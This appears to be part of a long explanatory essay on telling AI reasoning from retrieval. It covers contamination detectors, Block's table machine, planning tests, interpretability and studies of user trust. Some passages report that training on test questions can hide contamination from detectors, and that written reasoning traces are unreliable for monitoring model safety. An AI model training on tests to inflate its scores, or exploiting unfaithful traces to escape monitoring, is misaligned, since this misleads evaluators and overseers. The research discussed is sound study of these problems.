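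At that stage some detectors worked reasonably well. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.75, and a method that compares the model with a reference model reached 0.89. The researchers then briefly trained the contaminated model on only clean problems using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers when the model attempts a problem. Min-K% Prob fell to 0.61 and the comparison method to 0.80. After a longer run of 156 steps, which is still much shorter than the training companies give their reasoning models, the simpler detectors were close to guessing.

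After the short course of reinforcement learning, the model still benefited from having seen the test questions. It scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for a clean model given the same course. The detectors rely on the model assigning higher probabilities to seen questions than to unseen ones, and reinforcement learning had narrowed that gap. Wang and colleagues trace this to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much any unusual answer can change the model. When they switched clipping off, one simple detector lost only two points out of 100 instead of 14. Further ordinary training, without reinforcement learning, did not hide the contamination.

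Their other experiment is more worrying. They took four models that already wrote out their reasoning and, as the last step of training, trained them on test questions with worked solutions. Average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points. Almost every detector did little better than chance from the start, because the models had also become more confident on the half of each test they had not seen. This is what one would expect if the models had learned how to solve such questions instead of memorising the text.

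These were small models, and some of the tests have only 30 questions, so individual figures are unreliable. The study also doesn't show that any company has cheated in this way. But the decline appeared on two different base models, and it is large enough that when a detector finds nothing in a reasoning model, that is now very weak evidence that the model was not trained on the test.

Later work agrees that contamination can outlast further training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that when test questions were in the earliest training data, both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning widened the contaminated model's lead over a clean one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment the lead shrank from nine points to five, so the effect seems to depend on when the questions enter the training data. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for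 traces of contamination in the model's internal layers instead of its word probabilities, and report better detection after reinforcement learning than older methods. Their method needs the model's weights, which rules out most of the chatbots people use.

### The home-made checks beside their counterparts

Each of the common novelty checks resembles something researchers do.

| Home-made check | Research counterpart | What the user's version lacks |
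|---|---|---|
| Searching the web for an earlier answer | Overlap search in the training data | The data itself, and a fixed rule for what counts as a match |
| Rewording or altering a known question | Perturbation tests | Many questions, and people who try both versions |
| Inventing a puzzle | Hidden tests such as GSM1k, or tests with constantly renewed questions | Many questions, and an older set of equal difficulty |
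| Asking the model whether it knows the question | Completion and membership tests | Word probabilities, and unseen texts for comparison |

Users also don't know how often their checks go wrong. The surveyor could estimate this roughly in an afternoon by collecting ten land-division problems whose solutions he knows are online, rewording each one as he did with the field, and counting how many solutions his search finds. If it finds four, his search catches roughly 40% of such solutions, and he can use that rate to judge how strongly a failed search suggests that a problem is new. The test wouldn't cover solutions in textbooks or private data.

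A control takes even less effort. Someone who asks a chatbot to complete a famous riddle can also ask it to complete one that a friend made up that morning. If the model completes the friend's riddle almost as well, its success with the famous one is little evidence of memorization. Reddy M and Karmakar asked their models more than 3,000 questions of each kind without this comparison, so a careful amateur who made it with twenty riddles could draw a sounder conclusion than they did.

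Researchers often face the same limits as users. They can't see the training data for most commercial models, and most of their methods miss semantic duplicates, as the surveyor's web search does.

Users who keep their prompts private have also arrived at the precaution that GSM1k and First Proof depend on. Zhang and colleagues still had to send the GSM1k questions to commercial models to test them, so they held back a few finished problems that no company had received. A home tester can do the same by keeping two or three puzzles in reserve and using them only when a model does suspiciously well on the others.

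## Whether an answer that was not retrieved must have been reasoned

Suppose the surveyor draws a new field, turns off web search and the chatbot's memory, and again gets a correct division. He can be fairly sure that the model didn't copy those boundary lines, but it may not have reasoned either. Reasoning here means reaching the answer through steps that would also work on other fields. In step 4 of his argument, he infers reasoning from the absence of copying, but a model can reach a correct answer in several other ways.

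### Luck, shortcuts, blends and tools

An answer that was neither retrieved nor reasoned may be a lucky guess. Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, from May 2023, includes a puzzle in which seven copies of the word SEVEN add up to FORTY9 and each letter stands for a digit. (The solution is 7 × 30,807 = 215,649.) ChatGPT proposed N = 7, which is right because seven 7s make 49 and the total has to end in 9. A tester who stopped there might have credited ChatGPT with that argument, but it later proposed N = 1, on the grounds that seven Ns add up to 9. A blind guess is right one time in ten for a single digit and half the time for a choice between walking and driving. The surveyor can ignore luck because hardly anyone could divide an irregular field into three equal shares by guessing.

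He should worry more about shortcuts that happen to give the right answer, like the weak bias towards walking that led one model to the right answer about the car wash. Suppose his field has four straight sides. A tempting shortcut is to divide the road side and the back boundary into thirds and join the marks. If the back boundary is parallel to the road, all three plots have the same area. If it isn't, the middle plot is still a third of the field, but the outer two differ in area. A surveyor whose first field had parallel boundaries would check the areas, find them equal and expect the shortcut to work on the next field.

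A model can also blend several remembered solutions. Mixing the numbers from two worked examples would give the heirs unequal plots. Mixing the methods might work, though, if one example shows how to divide an area and the other shows how to keep each plot on the road. Much of the dispute among researchers is about whether to call this reasoning.

Many chatbots can also write a short program, run it and report the result. The model then decides what to calculate, and ordinary software does the calculation. The heirs are no worse off, and the program may well work on the next field too. But the surveyor has learned little about how the model would do in an app that can't run programs.

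Sometimes the user supplies the missing step without realizing it. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues. A Scientific American reporter told ChatGPT that two missiles, 1,317 miles apart, were flying towards each other at 9,000 and 21,000 miles per hour, and asked how far apart they would be one minute before they collided. They approach each other at 500 miles a minute, so the answer is 500 miles. ChatGPT calculated the 500 but kept subtracting it from 1,317 until the reporter said that the starting distance was irrelevant. When the reporter changed the missiles to boats and used new numbers, ChatGPT made the same mistake.

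### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that answers everything sensibly by retrieval alone. He was writing about the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In his example, a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes sense. To keep the machine's replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

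This machine could solve a puzzle the judge had invented that morning, because the programmers' list would include that puzzle along with every other. No novelty check based only on the answers could reveal that the machine was looking them up. Block still concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies comes from the programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how a system produces it.

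To show that this is how people already think, Block describes a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop admiring his chess, though his moves would be just as good.

Nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Even for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

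Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question round and calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles about 17 times every second, and

longest conversation in seconds = log₂(bits the machine can store) / 16.7

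A ball-shaped store with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, has room for about 1.7 × 10²⁸ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 94, so the machine runs out after 5.6 seconds, or roughly 19 words. Shieber also calculated an upper limit of about 27 seconds by assuming the densest storage that physics could allow. Making the store bigger eventually stops helping, because signals from its far side take too long to arrive.

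The same kind of arithmetic can help the surveyor. If he describes a six-sided field by giving two three-digit numbers for each corner's position, there are 10³⁶ possible descriptions. Many of them wouldn't make a proper field, but the rest are still far more than any model can store. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. If the model correctly divides several fields he draws at random, it can't have looked up the answers, but it may have memorised a method, or a shortcut that fits all the fields he tried.

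### Objections to Block

Block expected the objection that the machine is impossible. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Shieber answered that the Turing Test can still be good evidence of intelligence in the real world, where no such machine can pass it. Block's reply succeeds as a point about what "intelligence" means, but Shieber's answer is more useful for judging a chatbot, which has to run on real computers.

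McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions where the table comes from. If scientists had a program that accurately modelled a human mind, other software could automatically convert it into a table of its responses, without anybody writing dialogue. McDermott argues that the table would then be the same program in a faster form, and that anyone who credits the original with thoughts should credit the table too. This makes the comparison with a toaster less obvious. But even in McDermott's version, the answer was worked out before the judge asked the question.

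The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's use of language reveals its lack of intelligence, and that Block was wrong to look for that lack in the internal process.

Block's machine never fails within its hour, so someone who only wanted good answers would have no reason to care how it works. But real memories have gaps. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. How a chatbot produces its answers matters to the surveyor because it determines what happens when he asks a question whose answer isn't stored.

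In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest assuming by default that a language model is such a table, then looking for evidence against it. They think there is enough evidence to reject the assumption, because models can blend patterns from their training data into genuinely new outputs as well as repeat long passages.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, rejects both the view that language models look answers up in a table and the view that they reason. In his 2024 article he calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a model rebuilds text word by word from patterns it has learned. It therefore mixes its sources, which can look creative but can also produce false statements. He compares testing models to asking job candidates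 why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may once have learned from the question how well a candidate could think, but now they mostly learn who has practised interview questions.

Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on planning problems, including some that involved rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block problems. The researchers then renamed the objects and actions, which made the problems look unfamiliar but left their logic unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while conventional planning programs weren't affected. Kambhampati concluded that nothing he had seen gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models reason.

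This was a good test because a model could have passed it, as newer models have. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning tasks of eight kinds. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
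|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the names hurt the weaker models much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they had been relying partly on familiar words. Gemini's written working shows that it often recognised the disguised tasks in four of the eight kinds. But this doesn't explain its success, because the number of tasks it solved fell only from 104 to 97 on the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised.

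Kambhampati could reply that the newer models have memorised planning strategies. Gemini often solved the block problems with a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. But this method works for any arrangement of blocks, so a model that carries it out correctly on new tasks is following a general method.

### Learned procedures

The study by Ruis and colleagues suggests where such general steps come from. To check their estimates of which training documents had influenced an answer, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents.

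The researchers looked for the answer to each mathematics question in its 500 most influential documents, including cases where separate documents gave the answers to the individual steps. They found it for 7.4% of the questions with the smaller of their two models and for none with the larger. For 13 of 20 sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, lower-ranked documents in the sample contained answers to some of the steps. By contrast, explanations of how to calculate a slope were among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents as the reasoning questions did.

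Ruis and colleagues call their results "evidence, and not proof". Their sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so the documents that mattered most could have been outside it. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the later training stage in which companies teach a model to follow instructions.

The disagreement with Kambhampati is partly about the standard for reasoning. He accepts that models find useful patterns, but he thinks reasoning requires the ability to establish from first principles that a hunch is correct. A pupil who calculates slopes with a formula learned at school might not meet that standard either. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models do reason when companies have trained them to imitate the form of human reasoning.

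In his slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kambhampati himself makes a good argument that models must do more than store text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a complete table of which word follows every possible sequence of 3,000 words would have 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with about 14,000 digits. A model with 176 billion weights has to compress this table by treating similar sequences alike, which Kambhampati calls generalisation. Compression makes some generalisation unavoidable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model generalises correctly or beyond, for instance, one kind of test.

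### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for intermediate steps directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". They could also manipulate that step to test whether the answer depended on it. A model that had memorised the whole sentence wouldn't need the step.

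Some calculations involve retrieving small facts. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a part of the model that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. A person who works out 36 + 59 also relies on remembering that 6 and 9 make 15. That doesn't make the whole sum retrieval, since the same fact helps with thousands of other sums.

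Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same internal addition mechanism for several tasks, including "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?" These questions share almost no words, so this is good evidence of a general procedure. But a model can have such a mechanism and still make mistakes. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research in which several models represented numbers as points on a helix to add them. One of them, GPT-J, got only 80.5% of two-digit additions right.

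A meaningful pattern inside a model isn't enough on its own to show that the model reasoned. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) put data about places, including rough coordinates, into a small, untrained neural network. A simple statistical method could recover an approximate world map from the network's internal activity. The network had only passed on information from its input. This is why it helps to change an internal step and see what happens to the answer. The surveyor can't do this with a commercial chatbot, and he can't learn from studies of a few simple questions how his own answer came about.

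### What written working can show

Users can read the working that many chatbots show alongside an answer, but it may not describe what the model did. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a standard search program's record of exploring it, and the path the program found. The trained models often gave a correct path after an invalid search record. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with the record from a different maze. Those models still did about as well, and accuracy dipped only when correct and swapped records were mixed.

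Writing something before the answer can help a model even when the text makes no sense as an explanation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and warns against relying on such text to monitor whether a model is safe. The models studied were small and trained on artificial tasks, and the written working of a large chatbot may be more closely connected to its answers. In Jo's car wash experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered correctly once the instructions made it state the purpose of the trip. But Kambhampati and colleagues are right that plausible working isn't proof. They also report a study in which people who couldn't check the answers were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw the working or a summary of it.

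Written working can still prove that a method is sound. Suppose the chatbot explains that it divided the field into triangles, added up their areas, and moved each boundary until every share was a third. The surveyor can confirm that this would work on any field with straight sides, however the chatbot got its answer. He can also carry out the method himself. If his boundary lines differ from the answer's, the chatbot didn't get them by following the method correctly. If they match, the explanation may be true, or the chatbot may have written it to fit the answer.

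The working an AI shows is sometimes clearer evidence of retrieval than of reasoning. For example, when GPT-4 mentioned May and June while solving an altered birthday puzzle that no longer contained them, those months must have come from the original puzzle.

### A sceptical reply that cannot lose

In another of Scientific American's puzzles, the solver must work out which of three switches controls a bulb on another floor, going upstairs only once. ChatGPT correctly suggested leaving one switch on for a while, turning it off, turning on a second and then feeling whether the bulb was warm. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said that when ChatGPT gets logic right, it is "just proof that there was a lot of that logic" in the text it had learned from.

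He was probably right about this puzzle, since the magazine had published the same solution in 2014 and ChatGPT failed most of the other puzzles. Toyama also explained both sides of the debate about whether a neural network could learn logic from examples. But as a general rule, his remark makes scepticism impossible to refute, because any right answer would be credited to somebody else's earlier reasoning, while a wrong answer would be taken to show that the model can't reason.

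The phrase "that logic" is ambiguous. It could mean the same puzzle or a close equivalent, in which case the claim is testable and a search of the training data might confirm it. It could also mean any example of logical thinking, but then the claim is true of every successful model and every educated person. That broader claim does not show whether the model reasons, because learning from examples is one way to acquire the ability.

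A sceptic can avoid this by saying in advance what would count as evidence against the claim. Such evidence could be consistent success on problems drawn at random from a range too large to memorise, success when the problem's wording is disguised, or a change in the answer when researchers alter an internal step. Kambhampati's test with disguised names met this standard. The results for GPT-4 supported his conclusion, but the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro now count against extending it to all language models.

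### Proofs that nobody had found

The AI proofs of 2026 are the hardest results for a pure retrieval theory to explain. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

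The failure to find an earlier proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about as strong as such evidence can be, because generations of mathematicians had looked for one and anyone who found it would have become famous. Luck can't explain a valid argument whose original version ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Nor can the Clever Hans effect, which requires a questioner who knows the answer, because nobody did. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof isn't evidence of what Claude would have done alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

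Another result from that month concerned how the work of multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated proof settled the question at about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have got it wrong.

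Even when a model is paired with a checker such as Lean, as Kambhampati recommends, the model has to contribute a good sense of which steps to try. Someone who favours approximate retrieval could still argue that the model only suggests ideas and the checker does the reasoning by rejecting the bad ones. The checker does make the final result trustworthy, but it can only check the proofs it receives. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, like the number of conversations in Block's table, so a system that proposed steps blindly would almost never reach a valid long proof.

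New proofs still depend on earlier work. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts examined and accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, also objected that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Human mathematicians build on earlier results too, so relying on them doesn't count against reasoning.

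These proofs refute the claim that language models can only retrieve, but they are weak evidence of how a model produced the surveyor's answer. Alpöge is a professional mathematician who guided the model's approach, and the public hears mostly about attempts that succeed. The surveyor may be using a smaller model with its thinking mode off and getting a reply in a few seconds. Even the strongest model can recite a solution when the question resembles one it has memorised.

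The surveyor would learn more about his own chatbot by giving it several more fields, including some whose back boundary isn't parallel to the road. If it used the shortcut, the outer heirs' plots in those fields will be unequal.

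## From one striking answer to trust in use

Suppose the surveyor draws five more fields at home, and the chatbot divides all of them correctly. He would then conclude, by step 5 of his argument, that it will do well on other questions of this kind. He is likely to act on that conclusion, but five fields is a small sample, and he picked them himself.

### Five right out of five

Imagine a chatbot that gets 45% of such fields wrong. The chance that it gets five randomly chosen fields right is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard of confidence, five correct answers therefore rule out failure rates above about 45% and nothing lower. After n correct answers out of n,

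highest failure rate still compatible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the surveyor checks twenty fields and finds no mistakes, this limit falls to about 14%. He would have to check 59 fields without finding a mistake to lower it to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be close to zero. If the surveyor has confirmed that the chatbot's method is sound, he can rely on more than the count, because the five fields then only have to show that the chatbot applies the method correctly. Most users can't judge a method, so they have to rely on the count alone.

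The calculation assumes that he picked the fields at random from those he will want divided. People who invent tests don't do that. With a pencil and ruler he will tend to draw tidy fields, while real ones have streams and curved hedges. If the same shortcut works on all five, he learns little more from them than he would from one. He would get closer to a random sample by taking twenty old jobs from his files without looking at them first.

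He also has to decide what counts as the same kind of question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can define a metaphor but often fails to recognise one in a text. A person who could define a metaphor well would find it easy to recognise one, so it is natural to expect the same of a model.

### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such expectations directly. They use the term "human generalisation function" for what a person believes about a model's chances of answering one question correctly after seeing how it did on another.

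Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise the estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how far the person generalised. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and the rest from a collection designed to be hard for language models. The survey didn't name a model.

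In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They ended up with 18,972 judgements, of which 18,480 are individual responses and 492 each combine at least eight people's responses to one pair. Because the researchers favoured pairs they expected to change minds, the total is weak evidence of how often a single answer does so in everyday use.

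These beliefs matter because people choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. A user who sees the stronger one solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks 100 questions of each of the three types, the stronger model gets 200 of 300 right, or 67%, while the weaker one gets 100% of its arithmetic questions right. The stronger model's user receives a larger share of wrong answers, even though that model is at least as good on every question.

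The stronger model also gave twice as many correct answers, so whether that user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The model is still the better choice for homework that the user can check, but it may not be for calculating the load on a bridge.

The researchers prove that the ranking can flip for any two models of this sort, provided the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, users ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. This shows that a flip is possible, but real users may choose their questions much more sensibly.

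Vafa and colleagues used BERT to simulate users and tested eight models on sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 ranked first when the simulated users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but last when they needed 99%. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much users doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 answered more of the first questions correctly, which made the simulated users more confident about the next ones, including those it got wrong.

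The result at the 99% threshold is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the worst. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392, so the simulated users were only slightly more confident about GPT-4's failures. No person in the study decided whether to use a model.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with newer ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to cause this kind of harm, although its users may also ask it harder questions. The findings about people are probably less out of date than those about models, but Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change too as they learned more about what models can do.

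### Hard successes and silly mistakes

People judge each other's ability by success on hard problems and failure on easy ones, and this usually works. Suppose a strong pupil solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. A correct answer to a hard problem is then six times as likely to come from the strong pupil, and a wrong answer to an easy problem is 20 times as likely to come from the weak one. A correct answer to an easy problem or a wrong answer to a hard one is much weaker evidence of who gave it.

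Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply this rule to ChatGPT. They collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and rated each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about one in five of the problems people found easy and about one in five of those they found hard, so a mistake on an easy problem was no better evidence of its ability than a mistake on a hard one.

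Participants still expected the AI to struggle with the same problems as people do. On average they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They then saw whether it had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another. By the researchers' figures, seeing it solve one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail on an easy problem lowered them by about five points more than seeing it fail on a hard one. In MIT IDE's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*, Raux says that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

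So people lose too much trust in a model after one silly error and gain too much after one hard success. Novelty checks tend to produce these two kinds of result. People who hope to be impressed try a problem that would challenge an expert, and sceptics try something like the car wash question, which most people find easy.

It is an overreaction only when a model's failures don't match what people find hard. GPT-3.5's failures on these problems didn't. If another model reliably failed the problems people find hard and solved those they find easy, the rule for pupils would work for it too. A user can't tell from one answer which sort of model they have.

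A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux gave people time to learn. Participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI, on two types of problem marked by colour, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. On the easy type, humans got 78% right and the AI 66%. On the hard type, humans got 23% right and the AI 66%. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard type. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both types, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human features, 15% chose it for both types and 73% found the best policy.

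The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the groups had only 59 and 58 people. The mistake also made little difference, since someone who used the AI for ten problems of each type could expect about 13 correct answers instead of 14. But the pattern fits the theory, because participants who saw the AI beat humans at hard problems seem to have concluded that it must be better at easy ones too.

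People also project their own preferences onto AI systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made choices about matters such as risk and sharing money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individual participants also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. Those with more experience of such systems were no more accurate.

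He and colleagues show mathematically how this can make an improvement harmful. In their model, the loss from a badly matched choice grows with the square of the mismatch, so a user who perceives half of the mismatch perceives a quarter of the loss. As an invented example, suppose she would lose 10 units by delegating a decision to an AI but perceives a loss of 2.5, and would lose 2.2 by deciding for herself. She decides for herself. A better version of the AI then reduces the actual loss from delegating to 8 and the perceived loss to 2, so she delegates and loses 8 units instead of 2.2. With other numbers, the improvement would help her.

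### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

The surveyor might also assume that a chatbot good at dividing fields is good at most things. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people make this assumption more readily about an AI than about a person. They used item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that uses scores to estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to both people's real scores and the scores people expected others to get.

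Their 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers had picked AI systems that did about as well on each topic as the people they were compared with. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

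Other participants saw the true scores after every set. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but after four rounds they still expected its scores to vary much less than they did. They also expected much stronger links between an AI's abilities than between a person's, although the real links were about equally strong. Someone who thinks this way and sees an AI do well at geometry will also expect it to do better at art history.

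This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which one answer usually didn't change people's expectations about an unrelated question. The trivia players saw scores for whole sets of questions, which gave them much more information than a single answer. Kelly and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2023 with systems that are now very old, and their participants had probably used few chatbots. It is unclear whether regular users still expect an AI to be so uniform.

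### Saying and doing

Most of these experiments measured what people expect. Reliance means acting on a model's output, and it can change independently of what people say about the model. In one experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), videos about language models changed participants' beliefs but had little effect on how often they accepted a model's answers.

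Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance on an AI tool by having people bid money to use it. The 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex ones with seven. They saw it fail once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Then they bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer set a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

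Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration had fallen much further, from 90% to 50%. Bids are an imperfect measure of belief, though. A low bid may reflect a dislike of gambling, or participants' doubts about the instructions they had to write for the tool.

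The researchers had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be luck. But participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell more after errors on easy diagrams. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI may be an exception to the bidding result. They bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and found it in an exploratory analysis.

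This result is evidence against the idea that every silly error drives users away. It may be weak evidence, because even the hard diagrams were fairly simple and participants could easily see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as they can learn it. Chatbot users usually see a handful of answers on unrelated subjects, so any pattern is harder to learn.

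In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux did find that the kind of mistake people saw affected whether they chose to use a chatbot. They showed current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones.

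The researchers could also see that 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use Dewey. Those are only about 15 people and six people, so the choice of link is the firmer result. The kind of mistake may have mattered more to these parents because they had seen only mistakes, while the people bidding on diagrams had also seen successes.

### A good record without feedback

People may trust an AI without first seeing a striking success. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied heavily on a language model from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

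Participants first answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer to each. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much the model's earlier record mattered.

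When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice 67% of the time from a model that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they accepted the helpful model's advice 38% of the time and the unhelpful model's 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. A good record can also mislead users. After a model had given four correct answers, one participant let it talk them out of a correct answer on the fifth question.

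The surveyor gives himself this kind of feedback when he checks the areas on paper. A novelty check doesn't provide it, because finding no earlier answer doesn't show whether the new one is right. Passing the check may still make users feel that they have tested the model, when they have only checked whether the question had been answered before.

Participants in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. A good record also helped the model more than it helped the person. People are easily persuaded on the questions used, since a separate group choosing between two answers got only 47% of them right. People would presumably be harder to sway on subjects they know well.

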